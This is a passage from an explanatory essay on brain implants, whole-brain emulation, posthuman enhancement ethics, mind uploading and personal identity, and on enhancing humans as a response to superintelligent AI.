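
The faster of the two participants typed 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, about as accurate as an able-bodied typist. Both used the device at home.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and has since passed 30. Seven of them had surgery at a London hospital in late 2025, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds* (2026) reports that each implant has 1,024 electrodes on threads thinner than a hair. According to company figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), some participants type 40 words per minute, and several have controlled a cursor faster than able-bodied people typically use a mouse.

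In November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the approval allows a late-stage study but not sales of the implant. In June a competitor, Paradromics (2026), implanted its first device for long-term use, which records from hundreds of channels. By September the participant, a woman in her sixties whose speech is hard for most people to understand, was using it to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

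Electrodes can lose contact with the neurons they record. In Neuralink's second patient, 39% of the electrodes were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, and Musk put the figure for the first patient at 10% to 15%. Long-term safety is also uncertain. Tu (2026) finds in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that the studies are small, sometimes include the same patients and often have incomplete follow-up. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such risks to speak again, but a healthy person would need a much larger benefit than any implant now offers.

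### How much information could pass through

Engineers measure the speed of these connections in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In 1993 Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, who otherwise had to choose from menus. At such a low rate, surgeons might not have to select the neurons precisely, because the brain could learn to use whatever connection it had.

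Vinge also suggested connecting to the optic nerve, which might carry about 1 million bits per second. Engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast connection without taking over an existing one would be far harder. For this, he proposed experiments on animal embryos, with the electrodes in place while the brain formed.

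A fast connection helps only if the person has enough to send through it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. They count the choices that affect the outcome of a task and ignore everything else, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist writes 120 words per minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

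2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers do not seem to be the reason people process information so slowly. In one record blindfolded solve of a Rubik's cube, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before making any moves. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second.

The table puts the various rates on one scale. The typing and speech-implant figures assume five characters per word and one bit per character.

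| Activity or connection | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Brown University's participant typing 22 words per minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink participant typing 40 words per minute | 3.3 |
| Speech implant from 2023, 62 words per minute | 5.2 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Fastest Neuralink participants moving a cursor | Over 10 |
| Expert typist | 10 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
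| Vinge's useful connection for patients | 100 |
| Vinge's connection to the optic nerve | About 1 million |
| Full capacity of the optic nerve | Up to 100 million |

Figures from cursor tests look high beside those for text because the software cannot predict the targets. Implants still produce text more slowly than a good typist. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second in a benchmark of its device, which it ran before its human trial began. The benchmark shows how much information the hardware can extract from a brain, but nobody has communicated at that speed.

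On these figures, an implant could help a paralysed person a great deal but a healthy person very little. Musk wants to overcome the slowness of fingers, and Zheng and Meister remark that he could just use a telephone. They think people overestimate how fast they think because being able to have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second feels like having them all at once.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, whose objection to the estimate appears in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say this control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. If they are right, a fast implant could do much more for someone moving a robotic body than for someone writing a letter. The figure is also only a rough average, since some of the studies that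 Zheng and Meister cite put reading and speech well above 10 bits per second.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all these measurements come from people acting through a natural body, so the brain could form plans faster than behaviour shows. Jiang doubts that planning would be faster by several orders of magnitude, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at its present speed.

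Even a slow message can require many electrodes. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle founded Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, but the argument is sound, and Jiang makes a similar one. More electrodes mean fewer errors, smoother control of robotic limbs and, eventually, richer artificial touch or sight.

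Reading more of the brain also creates a new delay, because the user has to confirm which words are meant as a message. A word can be active in someone's language system while they are still choosing between several, or after they have decided not to say it. An AI that predicted the user's intentions could reduce the number of confirmations, but it would then compose more of the message.

### Whether an implant could beat a screen

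Implants could also carry information into the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, object that screens already do this very well, because the eyes and visual cortex are good at taking in words. Sending the same words through a wire would gain nothing. To load knowledge faster than reading does, an implant would have to write it in the form the brain uses and connect it to the person's existing beliefs and skills. Scientists are a long way from understanding that form.

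The measured rates support the objection. The optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second, but a reader uses at most 45. The delay must arise after the information has left the eye, so text sent through an implant in the visual system would be delayed in the same way.

Getting around it would mean changing memories directly. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and allow about 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives an upper limit of 50 terabytes of storage. A Neuralink implant has one electrode for every 100 billion synapses. Its electrodes can record or stimulate neurons, but they cannot set the strength of a chosen synapse. Engineers also could not copy a memory from one person to another like a file, because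 no two brains have the same wiring.

Skills would be harder still. In Jiang's example, a pianist's ability depends on the size of the hands, the strength of the muscles and years of correcting errors by ear, so the same pattern of brain activity would not suit someone with different hands. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts into the brain, since facts do not depend on the body in this way.

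Researchers have altered memories even though no one fully understands how the brain stores them. Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2013) marked the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. They later switched those neurons back on with light while giving the mouse shocks somewhere else. The mouse then froze in fear when it returned to the harmless box. This created a false memory, but only by linking two real experiences.

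Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. They recorded its activity when a patient remembered images, and then stimulated it with patterns based on those recordings. Recall improved by about 35%. The stimulation helped the patients' brains store what they saw, but didn't add any knowledge itself. Each patient's patterns came from their own brain, which fits the claim about format. Many of the patients had poor memories, so a healthy person might gain less.

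The objection is therefore strong against the hope of downloading a language or a physics degree, but weaker against an implant that improved memory or attention while the person read from an ordinary screen. Such an implant might help a student learn somewhat faster, a much smaller change than Kurzweil's forecast of minds extended millions of times over. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any interface would let people keep pace with AI.

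### Copying a whole brain

Emulation would avoid the need to understand how a brain stores knowledge. A sufficiently exact copy would include the memories even if nobody could read them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the usual plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008):

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a millimetre and image every slice with an electron microscope.
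2. Reconstruct. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, and people correct the errors. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
3. Simulate. A computer calculates how the pulses of each neuron affect the others, and connects the result to a robotic or simulated body.

Researchers have completed the first two steps only for very small brains.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped | What simulations reproduce |
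|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, in 1986 | Crawling towards food |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | The whole brain, in 2023 | Parts of some circuits |
| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | The whole brain, in 2024 | Responses to taste, and the start of grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of about 500 | Activity in parts of the cortex |
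| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of about 1.2 million | No individual's brain |

The most impressive case is a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built from the connectome, giving every neuron the same simple electrical properties. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its feeding tube also became active. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions. Wiring alone can evidently explain some behaviour, at least short, direct reactions. The model did not include learning, hunger or memories of a particular fly's life.

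Biologists have had the worm's connectome for forty years, but no simulation yet reproduces everything a worm does, which is a reason not to expect too much from wiring alone. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated 136 of its neurons in a virtual body that zigzagged towards food as real worms do, but they had to adjust the strengths of the connections until the model behaved realistically. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how others responded. The connectome predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapses.

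Emulating a human brain would therefore probably require scanners to map its wiring and identify the molecules that determine how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience. Otherwise the copy might lack the person's memories. New methods that swell the tissue and label its molecules can reveal some of this molecular detail under an ordinary light microscope, but researchers have used them only on small samples.

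Simulations with far more neurons exist, but they do not copy any individual's brain. In 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of the mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. Wenlian Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain contains. Both teams filled in most of the connections from averages or coarse scans. A model built this way can help researchers study brain rhythms or disease, but it could not contain anyone's memories.

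The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1,400 terabytes of images. At that rate, a whole human brain would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes, and at $15 per terabyte, the disks alone would cost about $25 billion. Scanning would be harder to scale up than storage. Five electron microscopes needed about six months to image the cubic millimetre of mouse brain, so a human brain would need about 3 million years of microscope time, or 300,000 microscopes running for ten years.

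Reconstruction is currently the most expensive part. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the recent cost of a connectome at around $100 per neuron, down from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost about $7 billion and a human one about $8.6 trillion, more than a quarter of annual US economic output. The cost per neuron would have to fall ten-thousandfold to bring the human figure below $1 billion.

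AI could considerably reduce the work of mapping a human brain. Checking the fly connectome took about 33 person-years, and checking a human one at the same rate would take 20 million. Software already does most of the tracing, and better software could do most of the checking too. Researchers would still have to cut and image the tissue, though AI might help engineers design faster microscopes.

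Computing power may be less of an obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's pulses would take about 10^18 calculations per second, which the largest supercomputers now exceed. If the simulation also had to follow the electrical activity inside each neuron's branches, they estimated it would take about 10^22, thousands of times more than any present machine can do. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, and the simulations that could help settle the question are still limited to flies and worms.

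Current scanning methods also destroy the brain, so the original person would have to be dead already or die in the process. A failed scan could not be repeated, and even a successful one would not settle whether the emulation was conscious or still the same person.

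## Whether people would gain by leaving human limits behind

Even if one of these methods worked safely, people would still have to decide whether the life it offered was better than an ordinary human one, and whether they would be the ones living it. Bostrom (2008) is hopeful on both questions, arguing in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive.

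Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a being with at least one basic capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. The basic capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and feeling. Someone who remained fit and alert until 200 would count, even with ordinary intelligence, but a child who gained seven IQ points from embryo selection would not. Bostrom sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society, so his conclusion is only about whether such capacities would be worth having, not whether anyone should develop them.

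### Lives outside the human range

Bostrom's main argument is that greater capacities would allow a much wider range of thoughts, feelings and activities than present human capacities do, and it would be surprising if all the best lives fell within the smaller range. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, lakes and a sea. The tribe has good reason to expect valuable things out there before anyone has gone to look.

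Nobody can describe lives beyond human limits in any detail, but we should expect this if such lives exist. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom pointed out that chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human. Similarly, young children do not understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old who listens to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

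This makes it likely that some very good posthuman lives are possible, but it gives little evidence that people could easily find them, because the wider range also contains more ways for a life to go badly. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The sage has only seen the sea from a distance, so cannot tell the tribe whether people raised in the valley would do well beside it.

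Bostrom also argues that people already want more of these capacities. In one survey, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but later in the survey 64% said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. He suspects that people answering the first question wanted to sound at peace with death. Another possible explanation is that they answered it according to their own expectations of old age, as instructed, and many expect illness, while the second question described habits that usually keep people well. Under either explanation, a stated wish to die at 85 is weak evidence that someone would refuse extra healthy years.

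For mental abilities, Bostrom's evidence is that gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. Extra ability apparently still matters to someone who already has a great deal of it, whereas an extra $100 means little to a millionaire. Bostrom admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and that some people may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. He adds that if more ability is worth having all the way up to the level of the best living musicians, it would be odd for the benefit to stop exactly there.

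### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. They ask anyone who believes that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. That could be true, but most points on a curve are not peaks, so they need to explain why this one is. If they can't, they may prefer the present level only because it is the present one, an error known as status quo bias.

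A study of Californian electricity customers illustrates the bias. One group had reliable service, and the other had less reliable service at lower rates. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and only about 6% chose the one the other group had.

The test works well against the claim that nobody would benefit if all children became more intelligent, because none would get ahead of the others. If that were right, making every child less intelligent would do no harm. Hardly anyone believes this, because intelligence helps people design vaccines as well as win places at Oxford.

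Opponents can pass the test by explaining why the present level is worth keeping, and Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways of doing so:

- **Transition costs.** If everyone became four inches taller, people would need new clothes, cars and doorways and would gain nothing obvious in return. Becoming four inches shorter would be just as inconvenient. The present height is worth keeping because people have already built a world around it. More intelligent children would need new school curricula, but schools would pay that cost once and the benefits would continue.
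- **Evolutionary adaptation.** The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to ideal, since natural selection would have removed worse sizes. The argument is weaker for intelligence. Apart from their cost in food, which matters less now, larger brains made birth more dangerous before doctors could perform safe caesarean sections. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not make anyone happier.
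- **Risk.** If the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, it may be wise to leave things alone. Bostrom and Ord reply by imagining a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, medicine or most of the other benefits. It could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, and no *Australopithecus* is alive today to enjoy the results.

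A second test, which deals with these objections together, supposes that a poison gets into the water supply and cannot be removed. It will slightly damage everyone's brain, but doctors have a gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Nearly everyone would take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when the water was clean, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would probably be good in that case too.

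The example is clever but not quite neutral. People might refuse to add the poison because they think it wrong to damage someone's brain, whatever they think of a more intelligent society. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral objections and ask readers to consider only the consequences, but that is hard to do when the example involves poisoning people.

People can also prefer what exists without thinking it the best. Loving parents would not exchange their child for a slightly more talented one, and they make no mistake in refusing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with slightly better ones. Someone who felt this way about human nature could reject changes in both directions. The reason is weaker when the improvement is large, and weaker still if it would spare people from disease.

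The most serious limitation of Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is that it compares the present with nearby alternatives, which makes it a weaker guide to very large changes. If the ideal IQ were 140, raising everyone's from 100 to 110 would help, but raising it to 300 might be a disaster. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive about large changes. It therefore supports modest enhancement far more strongly than it supports becoming posthuman.

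Their argument about inequality has the same limitation. They ask anyone who opposes an enhancement because only the wealthy could afford it whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage. The question is a fair challenge to someone who objects to a small advantage, but it does not answer the fear of an elite that could dominate everyone else, because losing a few IQ points is not the reverse of gaining a hundred.

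### Gifts, human nature and dignity

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, objects to the attitude behind enhancement more than to its results. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, he describes this attitude as "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature, including human nature". Sandel thinks this drive for mastery makes people forget that their talents are partly gifts, which they did not earn and do not fully own.

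Sandel thinks that parents who cannot choose their children's traits have to learn to love someone they did not design, and that successful people who know they were lucky have a reason to share with those who were not. If parents could buy talent, he thinks, the successful might come to feel they owed nothing to anyone, and people might blame a child's disability on somebody's carelessness.

Sandel's position is harder than most to dismiss as status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord note that he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now. If so, he does not claim that the present amount is ideal. His argument is strongest against embryo selection by anxious and competitive parents. It is much weaker against a 70-year-old who wants a better memory, since that person is not designing anyone else's character. Vaccination also replaces chance with control, and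 it has not obviously made parents love their children less. Sandel would answer that medicine restores health instead of pursuing perfection, but that distinction is hard to apply to ageing, which is natural and also causes most disease.

*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) counts Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass among the "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to change human nature. Fukuyama, a political scientist, argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on something all human beings share, which he called Factor X. He described it as the whole combination of reason, emotion and moral choice that makes someone human, and thought that altering one part might damage the rest.

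The most troubling part of this argument is political. Slave owners and aristocrats falsely claimed that some people were born fit to rule others. If a few people became as superior in intelligence to everyone else as adults are to infants, a new aristocracy could make the same claim with better evidence.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that rights have never depended on equal ability. A brilliant physicist and a person with a severe learning disability have the same right not to be killed, because both can suffer and both have lives of their own. Neither fact would change if someone else became more intelligent. Bostrom likewise assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status. This answers the moral argument, but it would not protect ordinary people if the enhanced disagreed. Fukuyama's fear is a reason to worry about unequal enhancement, and it would be much weaker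 if everyone could have the same treatment.

A related objection holds that each kind of creature does well by being a good example of its own kind. A clover would not benefit from turning into a rhododendron, so perhaps a human would not benefit from turning into a posthuman. Shores (2009) reports Bostrom's reply that people, unlike plants, can have wishes about what they become, such as wanting to understand more. Schools also already change people in ways that nature did not fix in advance.

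Kass, a physician and bioethicist, argued that people take life seriously because it ends. He asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. The President's Council on Bioethics, which he chaired, suggested in *Beyond Therapy* that a very long life might be worth less if its end were out of sight. The council added that it would not want to shorten the present lifespan. Bostrom and Ord complain that it then dropped the subject without explaining why the present maximum should be best. The council pointed out that people in the United States gained 30 years of life expectancy in a century while the maximum hardly moved. Those gains do differ from raising the maximum, because they mostly let more people reach an age that some had always reached. But this difference gives no reason to think that the right maximum is about 120 rather than 90 or 200.

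### Moderate and radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar avoids the reversal test because he does not defend the present level of human abilities. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to the present human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond that range, mainly because he thinks much of what people value depends on having roughly human abilities.

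People who left human limits behind might lose interest in some of what they now enjoy. Chess is absorbing because no player can see to the end of the game, and a mind that could would find it as dull as adults find noughts and crosses. Novels, conversation and the company of unenhanced people might become dull in the same way. A radically enhanced scientist would be more useful, but chess and friendship are worth having for reasons other than usefulness.

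Bostrom would expect a mind that outgrew human games to find better ones, just as people who outgrow noughts and crosses can take up chess. He also lists conditions that would make a change least threatening, including that people keep their old abilities, their relationships and many of their desires. He grants that the change could be bad for some people, such as a man so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, one of which is that he stay human.

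Much of the disagreement is about whose judgement should count. Bostrom gives extra weight to people who have experienced more, because they are usually better judges. For example, many healthy people say they would rather die than be paralysed, yet most people who become paralysed find their lives worth living. An enhanced person who remembered being human would know both kinds of life. But someone who has joined a cult also remembers life outside it and prefers life inside, which does not prove that joining was wise. People will tend to approve of a change that alters their values, whether or not it was good for them. Small, reversible steps would at least give them a chance to notice a mistake, which favours starting with the moderate enhancements that Agar accepts.

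### The tedium of endless life

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a fictional woman who takes an elixir and remains 42 years old for 300 years. By then she is bored, cold and indifferent to everyone, so she refuses to take any more and dies. Williams argued that the same would eventually happen to anyone whose character stayed fixed. In his view, people need desires that give them a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or see their children grow up, and a person with a fixed character would eventually satisfy or exhaust them all. If someone's character kept changing instead, Williams thought it unclear why they should look forward to the life of the person they would become.

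John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. Climbing a mountain to prove that one can may be worth doing only once, but people return to good food, music and friendship throughout their lives without tiring of them, if they leave some time in between. Nobody has lived long enough to test this over 300 years, so neither philosopher has much evidence.

Williams also thought that death is usually a misfortune, because it comes while people still have desires that give them a reason to live. His argument therefore applies to endless life, not to a life of 150 years. Bostrom adds that people able to live very long lives would not have to, since anyone who had truly had enough could still choose to die. Even the average lifespan he assumes elsewhere, 1,400 years, is finite. At that constant death rate, only about 12% of people would live for more than 3,000 years.

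### Whether the same person would receive the benefit

A better life benefits a person only if that person still exists to live it. Bostrom imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who recognises that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life. If Bloggs lost all his memories, aims and habits and acquired Haydn's, there would be another Haydn, but Bloggs would have gained nothing. People who became posthuman could instead keep their memories and most of their personality while adding to them. Infants also change enormously as they grow up, and no one thinks growing up is bad for them.

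Uploading is more difficult because the brain itself disappears. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, works through several cases, all involving a man named Dave.

Suppose surgeons gradually replace Dave's brain, swapping 1% of it each month for circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. Dave is surely still Dave after the first month, and if each month's Dave is the same person as the last, he is still Dave at the end. Anyone who denies this has to hold that replacing 1% of a brain, or even a single neuron, can end a person's existence. A critic could say that Dave gradually ceases to exist. But ordinary brains also replace much of their matter over the years, and few people believe this is slowly killing them.

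In destructive copying, a machine scans Dave's brain, destroys it and runs a copy on a computer. If Dave would survive gradual replacement over 100 months, it seems he would also survive it over an hour or a second, and copying everything at once looks like the last step in the same series.

Now suppose that the scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, so that there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, killing BioDave should not turn DigiDave into Dave. Destructive copying then looks like death followed by the creation of a very good replica.

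The main theories of survival give different verdicts:

| View | Gradual replacement | Destructive copying | Two survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological: survival needs continuing memories and mental life | Dave survives | Dave survives, on most versions | Both have an equal claim to be Dave |
| Biological: survival needs a living brain or body | Dave dies if his brain was essential to him | Dave dies | BioDave is Dave |
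| Derek Parfit: what matters is psychological continuity, not identity | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

The psychological view has a problem if BioDave and DigiDave both survive, because they soon have different thoughts and so cannot be the same person. Some philosophers add a rule that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave died, so whether he was Dave would depend on what happened to somebody else.

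Parfit avoided this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by rejecting the idea that identity is what matters. He considered a person whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into separate bodies, each of which wakes with the person's memories. Neither is identical to the original person, but if only one transplant had succeeded, the person would have survived, so it would be strange to call it death when both succeed. On his view, if BioDave learned that he was about to die, DigiDave's existence should console him almost as much as a cure would, though many people in BioDave's position would find it very little comfort.

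Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. The survey asked not about uploading but about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of the respondents, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

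Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that the speed of replacement cannot matter. Replacing a brain's neurons at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days. If Dave survives that but not instant replacement, there must be some speed above which he dies, and any particular figure seems arbitrary. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car. If a mechanic scraps every part on one day and assembles the same model from new ones, the owner has a different car.

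Weber's explanation is that a lasting object causes its own later states, and new parts need time to become part of it. Suppose a brain has 100 parts and a new one takes three days to settle in. If surgeons replace one part a day, 97% of the brain at any time consists of settled parts, which largely determine what it does next. At ten a day the figure is 70%, and if they replace everything at once it is zero. This is a principled reason to prefer gradual replacement, although the three-day settling time is invented and Weber cannot say what share of the parts must be settled for Dave to survive. Chalmers also doubts how far such comparisons extend to people, since a person's survival does not seem to be partly a question about words, as the identity of a rebuilt ship may be.

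Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi are more pessimistic, arguing that a person cannot vanish from a body in Australia and appear in a computer in America without passing through the places in between. Chalmers answers that a university can move to another town by decree, and a database can move between computers. His examples show that some things can move this way, but a university is partly a legal arrangement, and a person may not be.

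Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. But today's scanning methods are destructive, and no one can yet replace living neurons one by one with artificial ones.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

None of this matters to Dave if the upload feels nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside might take him for a native speaker, although he understands no Chinese. In his view, a computer also manipulates symbols without understanding them. Searle thought that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology, and that a simulated brain would not think, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone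 wet.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on what a thing is made of, and others only on how its parts interact. He uses gradual replacement to argue that consciousness belongs with the second kind. As circuits take over from Dave's neurons, there are three possibilities:

1. His consciousness vanishes suddenly. Then replacing one tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, must switch off a whole mind, which seems very unlikely.
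2. It fades. At some stage Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset is as red as ever, because the circuits make him behave exactly as before. He would be badly wrong about his own experience without being confused in any other way.
3. It stays the same throughout. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible.

Searle had considered a similar case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and took the bleaker possibilities seriously. He described a patient who goes blind as chips replace his brain, tries to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly report that he can see a red object. This is conceivable, but the patient's horrified thoughts would need to occur somewhere, and by assumption every working part of the brain is doing what it did before. This makes Chalmers's argument persuasive, though it rests on what seems plausible rather than on any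 known law connecting brains with experience. Chalmers accepts that fading consciousness is strange but not logically impossible.

Schneider raises a more practical objection in *Artificial You* (2019). Chalmers's argument concerns a perfect functional duplicate, which engineers may never build. Their chips might copy most of what neurons do but leave out something that consciousness requires. The objection applies directly to the simulations described in the previous section, which use greatly simplified neurons. Schneider suggests testing chips in one part of a living person's brain and asking whether any experience is missing. A reported loss would be a strong warning, but a report of no loss would prove less, because a chip that perfectly reproduced the region's outputs would lead to the same report whether or not the experience had gone.

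Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once they have friends with partly artificial brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but Searle's patient would also have convinced his friends. If Searle is right, a whole society could upload itself and declare the process a success even though none of the uploads were conscious.

### A mind that grows without limit

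Vinge saw a problem even in the best outcome he could imagine, and it would remain if uploads were conscious and gradual change preserved the person. He thought that after a few thousand years, an immortal mind whose abilities never grew would seem more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. Bostrom agrees that a very long life would need continuing mental growth to avoid repeating itself. But Vinge asked what fellow feeling a mind could have with its original self once it had grown great enough.

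Even if an enhanced mind kept every memory, doubling in size each century would leave the original as less than a thousandth of it after 1,000 years. A chain of small changes would still connect the two, which is enough for survival on most psychological views of personal identity. But the person who took the first step might have as little in common with the eventual mind as an infant has with the grandparent it becomes. Unlike an infant, an adult who chooses enhancement usually has many plans that the later mind could abandon, and hopes to see them carried out.

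Vinge expected the idea of a separate self to weaken as well. Minds connected far more closely than speech allows might copy parts of themselves, merge them with others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. It might then be impossible to say who had benefited from a longer life. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil might not fit such a world, because they assume isolated, unchanging minds with only slow connections between them. Much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, could still survive there. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants those things to continue, but not someone who wants to be there to enjoy them.

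## Enhancing people before, beside or instead of building superintelligent AI

Some supporters of cognitive enhancement are interested mainly in what abler people could do about AI. They have made four different proposals:

- **Enhancement instead of AI.** People would become superintelligent themselves and would not need to build a machine that was. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this as a way to avoid the alignment problem entirely, provided that enhancement comes first.
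- **Enhancement during a halt.** Governments would stop the development of more powerful AI, and people with enhanced minds would use the time to work out how to build it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this plan.
- **Merging to keep pace.** People would connect their brains to computers and become more capable along with AI. Kurzweil expects this to happen, and Musk has presented Neuralink as a step towards it.
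- **AI-assisted enhancement.** Developers would build AI that could speed up research on the brain but was too weak or too narrow to be dangerous. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), lists this among several possible intermediate goals.

An objection to one of these may not apply to another, and the objection that enhancement is too slow is the clearest example.

### Childhood and AI progress

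If parents chose an embryo this month, the child would be born in 2027 and could start work as a researcher in about 2052. By METR's measurements, the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four months. If that trend continued for three more years, they could complete tasks about 500 times as long as they can today, and the child would be two years old. By the companies' own figures, selection would have raised the child's IQ by about seven points. A second generation would take another 25 years.

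This defeats any plan to keep pace with AI by selecting embryos, but it doesn't affect enhancement during a halt in AI development, because AI would not be advancing while the children grew up. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development".

The halt would have to be long. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make large genetic gains technically possible within five to ten years. In that case, the first enhanced researchers would start work 30 to 35 years from now. Another commenter guesses that even a gain of 20 to 30 points would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation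 reach adulthood before going further. Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers would then need years or decades to solve the problem.

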